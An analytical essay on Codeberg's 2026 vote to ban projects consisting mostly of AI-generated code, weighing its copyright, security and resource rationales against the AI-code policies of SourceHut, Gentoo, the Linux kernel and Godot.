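# Why Codeberg banned mostly AI-generated code: copyright, licensing, security and the free-software commons

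## Codeberg and the vote of July 2026

Codeberg is a website that hosts the source code of free software. Codeberg e.V., a non-profit association in Berlin, runs it on donations and membership fees. In July 2026 the association's members voted to stop hosting projects that consist mostly of code written by generative AI, on the grounds that such code has an unclear copyright status and few safeguards against harm. The new rule (the AI clause) entered the site's Terms of Use almost immediately.

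Few hosts have gone as far as Codeberg. In *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI*, Borisov counted the rule among the clearest platform-wide restrictions on generated software. He contrasted it with GitHub, Microsoft's much larger rival, which is building AI assistants and autonomous agents throughout its platform.

### Forges, licences and generated code

Codeberg and GitHub are code forges. A forge stores each project in a repository, which holds the project's files and their full change history, and adds tools for working on the code together. Users report bugs in an issue tracker. Someone who wants to change the code opens a pull request, a proposed edit that the project's maintainers can discuss and then merge or reject. Many forges also offer CI/CD, in which the forge's machines automatically build and test the software after each change and sometimes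 publish a new release. The forge's operator pays for the storage and machine time.

A maintainer can copy a repository and its history to another forge with a command or two. Issues, old discussions and incoming links are harder to move, so a project that has to leave a forge risks losing them.

Copyright covers code by default, so publishing it does not by itself give anyone the right to reuse it. A free licence lets anyone use, study, change and share the software, which is often called FLOSS (free/libre and open-source software). A permissive licence such as MIT requires little more of people who reuse the code than keeping the copyright notice. A copyleft licence such as the GPL also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same licence. Both kinds rely on copyright, so a forge that requires free licences has a reason to care whether code is under copyright at all.

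Large language models (LLMs) are AI models trained on large amounts of text and code that produce new text and code on request. Programmers use them to finish a line, write a single function or do the whole job. Vibe coding is the extreme case, in which a person builds software by instructing a model and writes or reads little or none of the code. Codeberg described the vote as one on "vibe-coded projects", but the clause itself depends on how much of the code an AI tool wrote. It could therefore also cover a project whose developer generated nearly all the code but read every line. Borisov noticed that the clause has no exception for generated code that a human has since reviewed.

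### The association behind the site

Codeberg runs Forgejo, a free-software forge that anyone can install on their own server. According to Codeberg's *Frequently Asked Questions*, most of the service runs on the association's own hardware in a rented facility in Berlin, where another volunteer-driven association provides the network connection and rack space. Commercial hosting firms handle backups and some other side tasks.

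Codeberg runs a large service with a small staff and little hardware. In a newsletter from late 2025, it counted more than 300,000 repositories and 200,000 registered accounts. Two part-time employees and a group of volunteers ran the service on three servers, one of them an older donated machine. The association had spent only about €300 in all of 2019. By the time it published its budget plan for 2026, its first public one, it had 1,691 paying members, about 40% more than the newsletter had listed. It had no large sponsor, venture investor or big customer.

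An account on the site is free but carries no vote. Only the association's active members can vote, and in late 2025 they made up 786 of its 1,208 members. Nearly all the rest were supporting members, including 61 companies, which can join only without voting rights. The whole membership meets once a year in the Annual Assembly, which elects a Presidium of up to eight people every two years. The Presidium carries out the proposals that members accept and appoints an Executive Board of at most three people to handle daily operations.

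Codeberg already restricted what it hosted before it adopted the AI clause. Public projects must carry a free licence. Contributors to free software may keep up to 100 MB of private material, and anyone who expects to use more than 750 MiB of Git storage should ask first. The association refuses to sell exceptions to these rules, partly because paid support for proprietary work might endanger its non-profit status and partly because it does not want to become a general-purpose forge. The AI clause differs from the older rules in restricting how people make their work, rather than the terms on which they share it or the resources they use.

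Several well-known projects had moved to Codeberg in the two years before the vote, often because they were frustrated with GitHub. The developers of the programming language Zig left GitHub in November 2025 after about ten years. They complained in *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025) that GitHub's engineering culture had decayed under Microsoft and that its once quick interface had become sluggish and often broken. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, opened a presence on Codeberg in February 2026 and blamed GitHub's attempts to push Copilot, its AI coding assistant, onto projects. The founder of the web browser Dillo had also objected to GitHub's focus on generative AI. According to *One Year with Codeberg*, Guix, a package manager and Linux distribution from the GNU project, moved after a contributor proposed it in February 2025 and the project debated it for two months, the longest period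 its rules allow.

Some of these projects came to Codeberg because they disliked AI on their old forge. That dislike may partly explain the vote, but the projects that host code on Codeberg and the people who pay to join the association are different groups, and the ballot did not record voters' reasons.

### The ballot

The Assembly discusses proposals live, and members vote on them online afterwards. Codeberg keeps its Terms of Use in a public repository called "org", so an amendment is a pull request. The one for the AI clause is number 1253, which the blogger マリウス, in *I Regret Migrating to Codeberg*, dates to 29 June 2026. Voting lasted 14 days and ended on 22 July, according to the Linux news site OMG! Ubuntu (2026), so it began around 8 July.

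Codeberg announced the day after voting closed that 358 members had voted in favour and 144 against, with 14 abstaining. Turnout was around 50% of active members, which Codeberg described as high. It also said the motion was the more controversial of the two on AI.

The share of members who supported the ban depends on who is counted. Of the 502 who voted for or against it, 358 (71%) were in favour. Including abstentions, supporters cast 69% of the 516 ballots. Codeberg gave the turnout only roughly, as half of the active membership. That implies about 1,030 active members, of whom about 35% voted for the ban and 14% against. If turnout was 45%, supporters made up 31% of active members; if it was 55%, they made up 38%. Holwerda reported on the technology site OSNews that over 70% of Codeberg's members had voted for the ban. That is the share among those who took a side, about double the share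 of the active membership.

A margin of five to two is a clear result in any association, and members who don't vote leave the decision to those who do. I find it more striking that only about a thousand members could vote on the rules for more than 200,000 user accounts.

[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The gap between members and users is wider: about a thousand people could vote on the rules for more than 200,000 accounts."]

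In the other AI motion, the association declared that neither the forge nor its associated services use, or will use, the code and data of projects and users to train generative AI tools such as LLMs. It also said it believes these technologies are incompatible with the responsible creation and upkeep of free software. Posch (2026), in *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency And LLM-Generated Code Projects*, described this motion as forbidding the scraping of project code for LLMs, but the adopted text is narrower and binds only Codeberg. Anyone can still download a public repository, and AI companies' crawlers continue to visit the site in large numbers. The motion assures users that their host will not train AI on their work, though OMG! Ubuntu thought Codeberg was never likely to do so.

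Members also passed a separate motion that names cryptocurrency-related projects as an example of content harmful to Codeberg's reputation.

### The debate before the ballot

The vote count is public, but much of the deliberation is not. *Codeberg bans vibe-coded projects and Theo regrets donating* summarises a video by Theo, a critic who had moved to Codeberg and donated thousands of dollars weeks earlier. According to the summary, members debated the change in a forum that outsiders cannot read. Codeberg reportedly replied that its volunteers lack the capacity to publish ongoing discussions and that anyone can join for a small yearly fee. A Presidium member compared the closed forum to a lawmaker's unfinished bill. Theo thought the comparison was a poor fit for a project built on openness, and pointed to Linux kernel developers, who argue on public mailing lists. This account is second-hand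 and comes from one side of the dispute, so its details deserve some caution.

One member who took part in the Assembly later described it on Hacker News, a technology discussion site. The member recalled that each proposal got a short presentation and a few minutes of questions. The text was already final by then, so people could ask for clarification but not for changes. The member tried to ask whether AI-generated projects were straining the servers, but phrased the question badly and got an answer about crawlers. An email then invited members to agree, disagree or abstain. This is one person's recollection, and the member did not know how many voters had attended the meeting.

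The discussion under the cryptocurrency motion supports part of this account. In traeai's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency Projects*, a copy of that thread, the motion's author turns down a suggested rewording because the text had already gone out for votes, and adds that the Presidium or the Board could make small clarifications later. This shows that the text was fixed during the ballot, but not that members had no chance to shape it earlier. By マリウス's dating, about nine days passed between the AI proposal and the start of voting.

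Nine days is short compared with the process for Codeberg's previous large change to its terms. In 2025 the association rewrote its definition of an acceptable free licence after long discussions with members and the wider community. This time マリウス, who had no project that either ban would affect, learned of the changes from a banner on the site when they were already settled. He wished the banner had appeared while the question was open, with a link to a discussion or a poll. The pull request was public, but that is a weak form of notice because users had to know where to look. In the cryptocurrency thread, the Presidium said that any member may propose a reversal at the next Assembly, an option other users lack.

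### When the clause took effect

Codeberg's announcement gives no starting date. It first describes a planned change to the Terms of Use, but at the end links to the change as something already added. Other reports strongly suggest that the change had already taken effect. OMG! Ubuntu wrote on 23 July that the amendment "now prohibits" mostly generated projects. It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI* directed readers to the clause at point 2.7 of the Terms, and on 24 July Posch linked to the commit (the recorded edit) that added it. A commenter in the cryptocurrency thread, who did not speak for Codeberg, said that such changes apply as soon as members pass them.

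The clause was in the Terms by 24 July at the latest, and very probably by 23 July, within a day of the vote. Codeberg said that its moderators would not draw up a list of repositories to remove, and that people whose projects might no longer be welcome did not need to move them right away.

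## Codeberg's reasons in its own terms

Codeberg has explained its ban in two texts, the two-sentence AI clause and a much longer blog post that Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl published on 23 July 2026, the day after voting closed. Richter and Zijl belonged to the Executive Board that Codeberg had introduced in its newsletter in late 2025.

Members voted only on the clause, so the post has less formal weight, but it contains most of the argument. According to a copy of the ballot email on Hacker News, members voted on whether they agreed to the changes in the pull request, under the heading "Disallow vibe-coded projects (Terms of Use amendment)".

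### What the clause forbids

Under the first sentence of the clause, users "must not share projects that mostly consist of code written by 'generative AI'-tools". The rule applies to each project as a whole, so a handwritten project does not break it by accepting one generated pull request, nor does a programmer by letting a model finish an occasional line. Borisov also read the clause as allowing limited help from AI.

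The clause doesn't say how to measure "mostly". If a developer writes the 2,000 core lines of a program by hand and has a model generate 6,000 lines of tests, three quarters of the lines are generated, but the developer did most of the work that matters. The clause doesn't settle whether that project counts as mostly generated, or whether a project still counts if its author later rewrites the generated first version by hand. Borisov pointed out that Codeberg had not explained how it would decide, and that generated code is hard to recognise once people have edited it or mixed it with their own.

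In 2025 Codeberg widened its licence rule to accommodate books, art and presentation slides. The AI clause covers only code, so it does not apply to a generated novel or illustration, even though these raise much the same doubts about copyright.

The clause names Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, as examples, introducing them with the words "including services such as". The rule also applies to a developer who runs a freely downloadable model at home.

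Some press accounts describe a milder ban. Open Source For You's *Codeberg Bans AI-Generated Repositories To Protect Open-Source Commons* (2026) limits it to "unreviewed" projects and code "lacking human oversight", but neither limit is in the clause. The mistake may come from the blog post, in which Codeberg complains about projects that models generate without meaningful human oversight. As Borisov noticed, human review does not exempt a project. To comply, the project would have to be rewritten until it was no longer "mostly" generated. Moderators may well leave a carefully reviewed project alone, though, because Codeberg's informal guidelines give them some latitude.

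### The two reasons in the clause

The second sentence of the clause gives two reasons, each with a reference to older items in the same list, § 2 (1): generated projects have an "unclear copyright status" (items 1 and 3) and "little safeguards" against harmful code (item 5).

Item 1 requires a free licence for everything in a public repository. As quoted on Hacker News, it accepts licences approved by bodies such as the Free Software Foundation and the Open Source Initiative. It rejects Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or modified versions. Codeberg has described the requirement as an exchange in which it hosts people's work for free and they let others reuse, adapt and extend it.

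Copyright makes that exchange enforceable. Codeberg explains in its licensing guide that an author can attach almost any condition to reuse, and gives the joke example of a "coffee license", under which anyone who uses the work owes the author a coffee. If nobody holds copyright in a piece of code, nobody can attach a condition to it, copyleft included. The guide describes this problem for hardware, explaining that copyright doesn't protect physical objects and that this is the main reason no widely compatible copyleft licence can protect a device.

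Losing copyleft would matter to Codeberg, whose guide recommends it wherever possible. The guide especially recommends the AGPL, a version of the GPL that also gives people who use a program over a network the right to its source code. It warns contributors that a program under a permissive licence can become proprietary at any time. Code without any copyright would be at least as easy to make proprietary.

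Still, a lack of copyright cannot be the whole objection, because Codeberg accepts public-domain work and, in its FAQ, suggests a public-domain declaration to people who don't care about copyright. The objection must therefore rest mainly on the word "unclear". Programmers who give up the rights to handwritten code normally know that they held those rights. Someone who publishes a model's output may not know whether it belongs to them, to nobody, or to a stranger whose code the model copied. This reading makes the copyright reason consistent with Codeberg's older rules, although the clause does not state it explicitly.

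The wording of items 3 and 5 is missing here, and the press reports and the Hacker News thread repeat the references to them without quoting them. The clause shows only that Codeberg connects item 3 with copyright status and item 5 with harmful code. Any explanation of what item 3 adds to item 1 would be a guess.

The gap matters more for the second reason, because "harmful code" can mean malware or a vulnerability. Malware is code that someone wrote to do harm, such as a program that steals passwords. A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker can use. A model could produce either, but they require different precautions, and the clause does not distinguish between them.

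The clause is grammatically about projects that lack safeguards, although Borisov paraphrased it as a complaint that AI tools lack protections against producing harmful code. A tool's safeguards would include training a model to refuse requests for malware, while a project's are more likely to be people who understand the code and check changes to it. On that reading, Codeberg's worry would remain even if models became much safer, as long as nobody checked the code they wrote.

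Codeberg already had some power to act against dangerous projects. Its Terms, as quoted in *Per the service's terms, you may not express negative opinions about them* (Dr_Jeff, 2026), allow it to suspend any account used to harm Codeberg or its services, directly or indirectly, even in ways the Terms don't list. That power depends on what an account has done, while the AI clause applies before anyone has found harmful code in a particular project.

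### The case in the blog post

In the post, Codeberg starts from the view that free software is a social activity built on free sharing and mutual learning. On this view, even a tiny tool has value because others can pick it up, adapt it and start working on it together.

LLMs give people less reason to contribute to existing projects. Someone who wants to rename a folder of photos by date might once have found a small script, fixed a bug in it and sent the fix back. With an LLM, the same person can generate a new script in a minute, and the bug in the old one stays unfixed. If they publish the new script, the amount of public code grows, but the added code is single-use and no one maintains it.

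Codeberg is also concerned about trust between contributors. Maintainers spend a lot of time reviewing low-effort generated submissions, many of them well meant. It has become harder to tell which projects have an experienced developer behind them. Some people are accused of using an LLM for careful work they did themselves, while others tell their models to hide the usual signs. Reviewers therefore read everything with more suspicion, including work by contributors who have never used an LLM.

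Codeberg describes a vicious cycle. As working together becomes slower and less pleasant, more people generate programs for themselves instead. That leaves fewer people to maintain shared projects and more abandoned code, which makes collaboration even less rewarding. In the post, the association presents this as its own observation and cites no measurements.

Codeberg raises copyright in a single sentence of the same passage, about what it calls "license laundering". A model trained on a copyleft program may produce code close to part of it, and the person who asked for the code may then publish it without the copyleft condition, under a permissive licence or in a closed product. Codeberg gives no example of a project where this happened.

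The post is most specific about money. Codeberg says some projects with one developer and almost no users consume as many resources as some of its largest community projects, or more. They run heavy automated tests and often publish large releases, as a project with a whole team might. The association does not want to spend donations on what it calls "ghost projects".

Several commenters on Hacker News took this as an insult to people who work alone. One listed cURL, GnuPG, OpenSSL and other widely used programs as essentially the work of single contributors. The objection is a fair response to the post's rather dismissive tone. But Codeberg's complaint is only about projects that combine a lone developer with almost no users and heavy resource use, which doesn't describe cURL, since it has a great many users.

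Codeberg held this view of its resources before the vote. In its FAQ, it calls its infrastructure and the environment "common goods" and asks people not to waste them. It also stopped offering automatic mirrors, which keep copying a repository from another site, because people who tried Codeberg and left did not delete them. AI is not the only source of waste. In *More power for you*, a post about storage limits, Codeberg said it had found encrypted personal backups among its biggest repositories, along with many projects that were not obviously useful to it.

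Much of the rest of the post concerns the AI industry: crawlers that overload Codeberg's servers, more expensive hardware, and data centres that use energy and water and pollute their surroundings. These complaints help explain the association's hostility to LLMs, but they support the ban only indirectly. Removing a generated project won't stop a crawler or make a drive noticeably cheaper. Hardware prices are relevant because they raise the cost of storing any project, including those nobody uses.

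### Which text gives which reason

| Reason | AI clause | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| The code may have no clear owner | Yes | Barely |
| The code may copy copyleft work | Perhaps, as part of "unclear copyright status" | Yes, in one sentence |
| The code may be harmful | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Projects waste donated resources | No | Yes, at length |
| Collaboration and trust suffer | No | Yes, at length |

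Press reports explained the ban differently depending on which text their writers relied on. The French site Developpez, in *Codeberg, l'alternative à but non lucratif à GitHub*, presented it as a legal and security measure, as the clause does. OMG! Ubuntu quoted the clause but attributed the ban to the cost of storage and CI/CD. It's FOSS mentioned servers, trust and the finances of a small non-profit. Posch cited licence "whitewashing", hardware costs and damage to the community, all of which come from the post.

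Codeberg has not explained why its two texts differ, so any explanation is an inference. The texts most likely have different purposes. The clause presents the ban as an application of rules that users had already accepted, which is why each reason comes with a reference. A moderator can then tell a user that a project fails an existing requirement, which is easier to defend than a general dislike of how the user works. The post is meant to persuade users and donors, and to answer concerns raised in the discussion.

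Timing may have contributed. If the AI motion followed the same practice as the cryptocurrency motion in the thread that traeai copied, nobody could have added a reason to the clause after the text went out for a vote.

But at least some voters seem to have heard about server load before they voted. The member who described the Assembly on Hacker News recalled that the presentation of the proposal had mentioned it. Codeberg's existing policy, stated in its FAQ, also lets it refuse service to projects that use an unreasonable amount of resources. Whoever drafted the clause left resource use out, perhaps because they cared more about copyright and safety than the three people who wrote the post did.

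### The case as three arguments

Codeberg's reasons are easier to test when laid out as arguments with separate premises. Some of the premises are Codeberg's own, and the rest are assumptions that its reasoning depends on but neither text states.

The licensing argument:

1. Codeberg should host public projects only if other people can lawfully reuse them on free terms.
2. A developer can promise those terms only for code that the developer has the right to license, or that nobody owns.
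3. Mostly generated code may lack human authorship, meaning the personal creative choices that copyright law requires, and so may have no owner who can license it.
4. Generated code may also reproduce other people's work without the conditions attached to it.
5. Neither the developer nor Codeberg can easily tell whether a particular project has either problem.

Codeberg therefore cannot rely on the licence file in such a project. Premises 3 and 4 are independent, and premise 4 is more serious for Codeberg because code that belongs to a stranger is not free to reuse, whatever the licence file says. If nobody owns the code, people can still reuse it, and the main loss is copyleft, because no one could enforce the GPL on it.

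A commenter on the Lemmy post *Codeberg seems to ban vibecoded Projects; reason might be german copyright law* suggested that the word "mostly" is meant to ensure enough human input for copyright under German law. This is an outsider's guess, but it would explain why the clause has a threshold. The threshold would help only with premise 3, because a project that is nine-tenths handwritten can still contain a generated function that copies someone else's.

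The security argument:

1. Codeberg should not host harmful code.
2. Free software is reasonably safe when people who understand the code write, review and maintain it.
3. Mostly generated projects tend to lack such people.
4. Generated code is harmful often enough for their absence to matter.
5. Codeberg cannot inspect projects one at a time, so it has to exclude the whole group.

Only premise 3 is explicit in the clause. The reference to item 5 suggests something like premise 1, and the other premises are reconstructed. Premise 5 is plausible for an association with so few staff and so many repositories. Plenty of handwritten hobby projects also have no reviewer, so premises 3 and 4 support the argument only if generated projects are worse than those, not just worse than well-staffed projects like the Linux kernel.

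The commons argument:

1. Free software depends on people who share, reuse and maintain one another's code.
2. LLMs lead people to generate single-use software instead of improving existing projects.
3. Generated contributions, and doubts about who wrote what, add to maintainers' work and reduce trust.
4. Mostly generated projects can take up far more donated storage and machine time than their value to other people justifies.
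5. Refusing to host such projects protects collaboration, or at least leaves more money for it.

Premise 4 could justify some restriction even if LLMs did no harm to free software in general, because a charity has to choose what it spends donations on. Premises 2 and 3 could be true even if every generated project on Codeberg were tiny. Premise 5 is the least developed in the post. Codeberg calls the change a "strong signal" about its mission, so part of the aim is to tell people what the site is for. The ban could do that even if nobody stopped generating code, since people can publish unwelcome projects on another forge.

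## Rival positions: exclude all AI-written code, or judge the code and its maintainer

Codeberg's threshold of "mostly" is open to objections from two sides. People who oppose generative AI altogether may ask why Codeberg accepts a project that is 40% generated, and those who care only about working software may ask why it rejects a generated project whose developer has read every line. Free-software groups had taken both positions before the vote. Five weeks after Codeberg announced the result, the code forge SourceHut moved to exclude almost all AI-written code.

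### Full exclusion at SourceHut

SourceHut announced new terms on 27 August 2026, which apply to new projects from 10 September. They prohibit "original content written with or which facilitates the use of" LLMs and other generative AI, including artwork, tickets and emails as well as source code. The ban has no threshold, so a single generated function in a new project breaks it. It also covers programs that facilitate the use of AI, such as a hand-written plugin that connects a text editor to a chatbot, whereas Codeberg's clause depends only on how the code was produced.

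The word "original" in the policy means that developers may still host mirrors of large codebases with looser rules, such as the Linux kernel, which is SourceHut's own example. A kernel contributor can keep a personal copy on the site and prepare patches there, but Linux as a whole could not make SourceHut its main home. SourceHut discourages private use of LLMs but does not forbid it. A programmer may ask a model questions, or have it check code for security flaws, and then write the published code unaided.

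SourceHut enforces its policy through an honour system, as it does with financial aid, where it gives free service to people who ask and doesn't check their income. It will not use detection tools or search for hidden AI use, but it will suspend users it catches lying. Projects that used AI in the past may stay if they stop, and SourceHut promises to act against anyone who harasses them over it. Projects that plan to keep using AI must leave as soon as they can, though there is no fixed deadline.

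Drew DeVault, SourceHut's founder, mentions cost. Vibe-coded projects tend to have elaborate CI/CD set-ups, large codebases and frequent commits, and their developers often abandon them. But the announcement describes the reasoning as "more about politics and ethics than anything else". The terms support this, since banning generated emails saves very little machine time. Licensing also matters less at SourceHut than at Codeberg, because SourceHut encourages free licences but doesn't require them.

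SourceHut's ethical argument starts from the issues on which a small company can usefully take a position. It stays out of the conflict over Palestine, for instance, because it lacks the expertise and its policies would change nothing there. But it works in software and open culture, so it believes it has a duty to judge what AI does to them. In its view, AI companies took huge amounts of free software, ignored the licences, and now charge for access to proprietary models while giving little back. It also objects to people using LLMs to escape copyleft, as in a rewrite of the chardet library.

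SourceHut concedes that LLMs have made free software more robust by finding real bugs, including security bugs, but it thinks the harm outweighs this benefit. Climate change is its largest concern, because planned AI infrastructure is expected to need about as much electricity as India. It compares LLMs to petrol cars, which are useful but which most people want to replace. It also worries about job losses, surveillance and programmers losing their own skills.

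Under this argument, even a flawless, well-maintained generated program would be unwelcome, so better models would not weaken the case much. But a ban on one forge will hardly reduce emissions. SourceHut points departing projects to Forgejo and even to GitHub, where their developers can go on using the same models and as much electricity. SourceHut itself gave a similar lack of effect as a reason to keep Palestine out of its policies. The ban makes more sense as a way to offer like-minded people a place to work, which is also one of SourceHut's stated aims.

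### Gentoo's ban on contributions

The Linux distribution Gentoo banned AI-assisted contributions almost two years before it came to Codeberg. Its Council voted unanimously on 14 April 2024 to forbid contributions made with the help of "Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools" (Górny, 2024, *AI policy approved*).

Górny had proposed the ban himself, citing copyright, quality and ethics. In his proposal on the Gentoo mailing list, he called the copyright status of generated content unclear and said there was a good risk that the tools would produce material Gentoo could not legally use. According to heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, his ethical complaints included wasted energy, the dismissal and exploitation of IT workers, and spam.

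The quality argument has held up better than one might expect of a judgement on the models of 2024, because better models make fewer mistakes without making contributors more careful. Gentoo's policy page, as quoted in the discussion thread *Gentoo AI Policy* (2025), acknowledges that LLMs can be a good help to careful people. But Gentoo cannot count on every contributor being careful, and others then have to find the mistakes.

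Gentoo's ban appears to be still in force. In August 2025, zyxhere (2025) quoted it on another project's mailing list as Gentoo's current rule, and readers were debating the policy page that September. There is no sign of a repeal since then, though nothing from 2026 confirms the rule directly. The Council can revisit the ban, but only for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns, so writing perfect code would not be enough.

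Gentoo's ban also covers only its own "original" content. Górny limited the proposal this way because a distribution mostly packages other people's software, and Gentoo could do little about AI use elsewhere. Its users can therefore still receive generated code, for example in the Linux kernel.

### A neutral host with rules about conduct

Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, wants GitHub to face competition, preferably from associations like Codeberg. In *Codeberg Divides*, Ronacher (2026) accepts that Codeberg may run its site as it likes. But he needs his infrastructure to be "predictable and reasonably neutral" towards the free software on it, not democratic, and he thinks a democratic host without a clear constitution can do worse on both counts than a corporation. The vote settled who had the authority to decide, but it did not make the decision a good one for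 people who already depended on the site.

Ronacher's practical complaint is about the word "mostly", because he can no longer say what percentage of his recent projects he wrote himself. A developer in that position cannot know whether the rule applies, and has to guess at the views of moderators and of a community that already sounds stricter than the text. He expects developers who fall between the two extremes to leave. He would prefer that Codeberg say so if it wants no LLM involvement, and write rules against spam and excessive resource use if those are what it objects to.

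Rules of that kind are common. GitHub, for example, forbids "automated excessive bulk activity", including spam and cryptocurrency mining, whatever tools its users write their code with. A host can measure storage and machine time without knowing who or what wrote a program. But limits on resources would not address licensing, since even a tiny generated project might copy someone else's code. Ronacher's alternative is therefore complete only if Codeberg's copyright worry is mistaken or another rule deals with it.

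A stricter rule can also leave users unsure what is allowed. In *Goodbye SourceHut*, Hårek says he had recommended the site for years but used LLMs for grunt work, proofreading and planning migrations. Some of this was still permitted, but he left because he didn't want to second-guess where the line was every time he published a change. Full exclusion is still easier to follow than a threshold, because most people know whether a model wrote any of their code, even if they couldn't say how much.

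The blogger マリウス, who writes all his code by hand, proposed labels instead of a ban. Authors would tick a box to declare that a repository contains LLM-generated code. Codeberg would move those repositories to separate infrastructure with fewer resources and fixed quotas, and might charge for the resources they use. Each repository could carry an automatic notice that Codeberg takes no responsibility for its quality, or even that Codeberg disapproves of LLMs. Only people caught making a false declaration would face a permanent ban.

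His larger worry is that once a host can exclude a whole category, it no longer matters whether a given program is legal, functional or useful, and the first ban becomes a precedent for the next. SourceHut's terms prohibited cryptocurrency content before they prohibited AI, and Codeberg's members voted against both in the same month. This gives his prediction some support, but bans on two unpopular categories are weak evidence that more will follow.

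Labels would deal with wasted resources and warn people who might reuse the code, but they would not make a doubtful licence valid. Charging for the extra tier would also conflict with Codeberg's refusal to sell exceptions to its rules. The scheme also gives people a reason to lie, since honest authors get worse service than dishonest ones who aren't caught.

### The Linux kernel's responsible human

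The Linux kernel is the best-known example of judging the result. Linus Torvalds, who has the final say over the kernel, wrote in July 2026 that Linux is "not one of those anti-AI projects" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He called AI a clearly useful tool and said anyone who disagreed could fork the kernel (start a separate version of it) or walk away.

Every patch to the Linux kernel needs a Signed-off-by line, in which the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* says AI agents must not add this line, because only a human can legally certify the statement. The human submitter must review all generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug has to try to reproduce it,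 then write a fix and test it, but it must never send a report itself.

A companion document, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, covers disclosure. It applies when a tool created a meaningful amount of a contribution, and exempts spelling fixes, simple code completion and mechanical renaming. Contributors should explain which tools they used, which parts those tools affected and how they tested the result. If a few prompts produced most of the code, contributors should include those prompts. They must also understand and be able to defend everything they submit, or maintainers may reject it without a detailed review.

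The kernel has no general ban on generated code. Individual maintainers can treat it like any other code, ask for more tests, or reject it, so a maintainer can impose something close to a ban on part of the kernel.

Until recently the kernel also required contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag to patches that an LLM had helped with. In July 2026 Brauner (2026) shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" in a documentation patch, because naming the model gave proprietary companies free advertising. In October Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, proposed dropping the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in the coming kernel version carried the tag, while developers believed that AI use was much wider. Many contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. By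 early November the requirement was no longer in the documentation.

The kernel's experience counts against マリウス's checkbox. Kernel contributors had little to lose by declaring AI use, apart from perhaps a stricter review, and apparently most still didn't. On Codeberg, users who declared it would lose resources. The threat of a permanent ban might persuade them to declare it anyway, but only if Codeberg could catch those who didn't. In a reply on the kernel's mailing list, Stoakes (2026) quoted his colleague Vlastimil Babka as saying that enforcement was impossible. A contributor can deny having used an LLM, and even obvious signs of one are not definite proof.

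Losing the tag has drawbacks. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blogger's attack on the change, argues that nobody will be able to tell whether an LLM introduced a serious defect. The US Copyright Office expects people who register a partly generated work to identify the human parts. LPAR fears that a kernel without records of which parts are human-written might lose its copyright protection, and that companies could then ignore the GPL and close it off. That conclusion goes too far, because the kernel contains decades of handwritten code that is still under the GPL. The concern is more serious for a new project that a model has written almost from scratch.

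Torvalds defended the approach in October by comparing LLMs with compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. Linuxiac quoted his sarcastic suggestion that developers should also give up compilers and write assembly code to prove that they understand their programs. The comparison shows that someone can understand code without having typed it, but it works less well for copyright. A compiler translates what a programmer wrote, while an LLM's output includes many choices the programmer didn't make and may reproduce someone else's code.

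DeVault (2026), in *AI in Linux*, objects to Torvalds on different grounds, arguing that the kernel has always been political. Torvalds chose the GPL partly to influence how companies behave, and rejected its third version for moral reasons. DeVault also argues that telling critics to fork the kernel is no answer, because hardly anyone could maintain a separate version of the world's largest software project. He asks how much carbon dioxide it is acceptable to emit for a better code review. Judging only the patch and its submitter leaves that question out.

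Judging each result also takes reviewers' time. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reported that a reviewer gave up the role because of the time wasted on poor AI patches. The outlet's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported Torvalds's view that AI-written fixes accounted for most of the progress in the latest kernel. These reports can both be true, because the kernel benefits from good generated patches by paying people, or relying on them, to sort out the bad ones.

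### Godot's middle course

Godot, a free engine for making video games, has too few qualified reviewers. In 2026 the Godot Foundation announced stricter contribution rules because those reviewers could not keep up with pull requests, which AI had made much easier to write but no easier to review.

Godot prohibits autonomous agents, vibe coding and any substantial piece of AI-generated code. It allows AI for small jobs such as code completion or find-and-replace, but contributors must disclose AI help in writing code. They may not use generated text to talk to maintainers, except for machine translation of something a person wrote. Newcomers with three or fewer merged pull requests also need permission before attempting a new feature or a major restructuring, even if they write all the code by hand.

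The policy requires human authorship, as Gentoo's does, and a responsible person, as the kernel's does. Its most distinctive reason concerns teaching. Volunteers put up with tedious reviews because the newcomer they help today may become a maintainer. They lose that reward when their feedback goes to a model. By contrast, the kernel's guidelines list suggesting a better prompt as one way a maintainer may respond to a generated patch.

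In Godot Forum's *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies*, one user wrote that nobody could enforce a complete ban because AI detectors are so inaccurate. Another replied that detection didn't matter because the aim was to train people, and compared the policy to Zig's ban on LLM pull requests. The reply is partly persuasive, because a newcomer who cannot discuss a patch is no use as a future maintainer, whoever wrote the patch.

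### Merging code and storing it

Godot enforces its strict policy on GitHub, which promotes AI coding. A project can exclude generated code without help from its host, because the project's maintainers decide what to merge, whatever code the host agrees to store.

A project that accepts a patch has to review the code and fix it later, so even a project with no opinion on AI has good reason to refuse code that its submitter can't explain. Refusal does the contributor fairly little harm, because they keep the code and can publish their own version. Codeberg pays for storage and machine time, deals with complaints, and puts its name to the site, but it doesn't have to read the repositories it stores or repair their bugs.

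Many of the arguments for exclusion are therefore weaker when a host makes them than when a project does. Gentoo's worry about careless contributors and Godot's about wasted teaching concern work that a host never does. The arguments about resources and licences apply much better to hosts.

The case for judging results doesn't easily apply to Codeberg either. マリウス argues that if Torvalds can treat LLMs as a tool and judge what they produce, a small forge can do the same. But kernel maintainers read the patches they accept, and Codeberg has nobody to do that. It can judge only what is visible from outside, such as resource use, complaints and whether a project has other contributors. Ronacher's rules about conduct are the part of the kernel's approach that a forge can use without reviewers.

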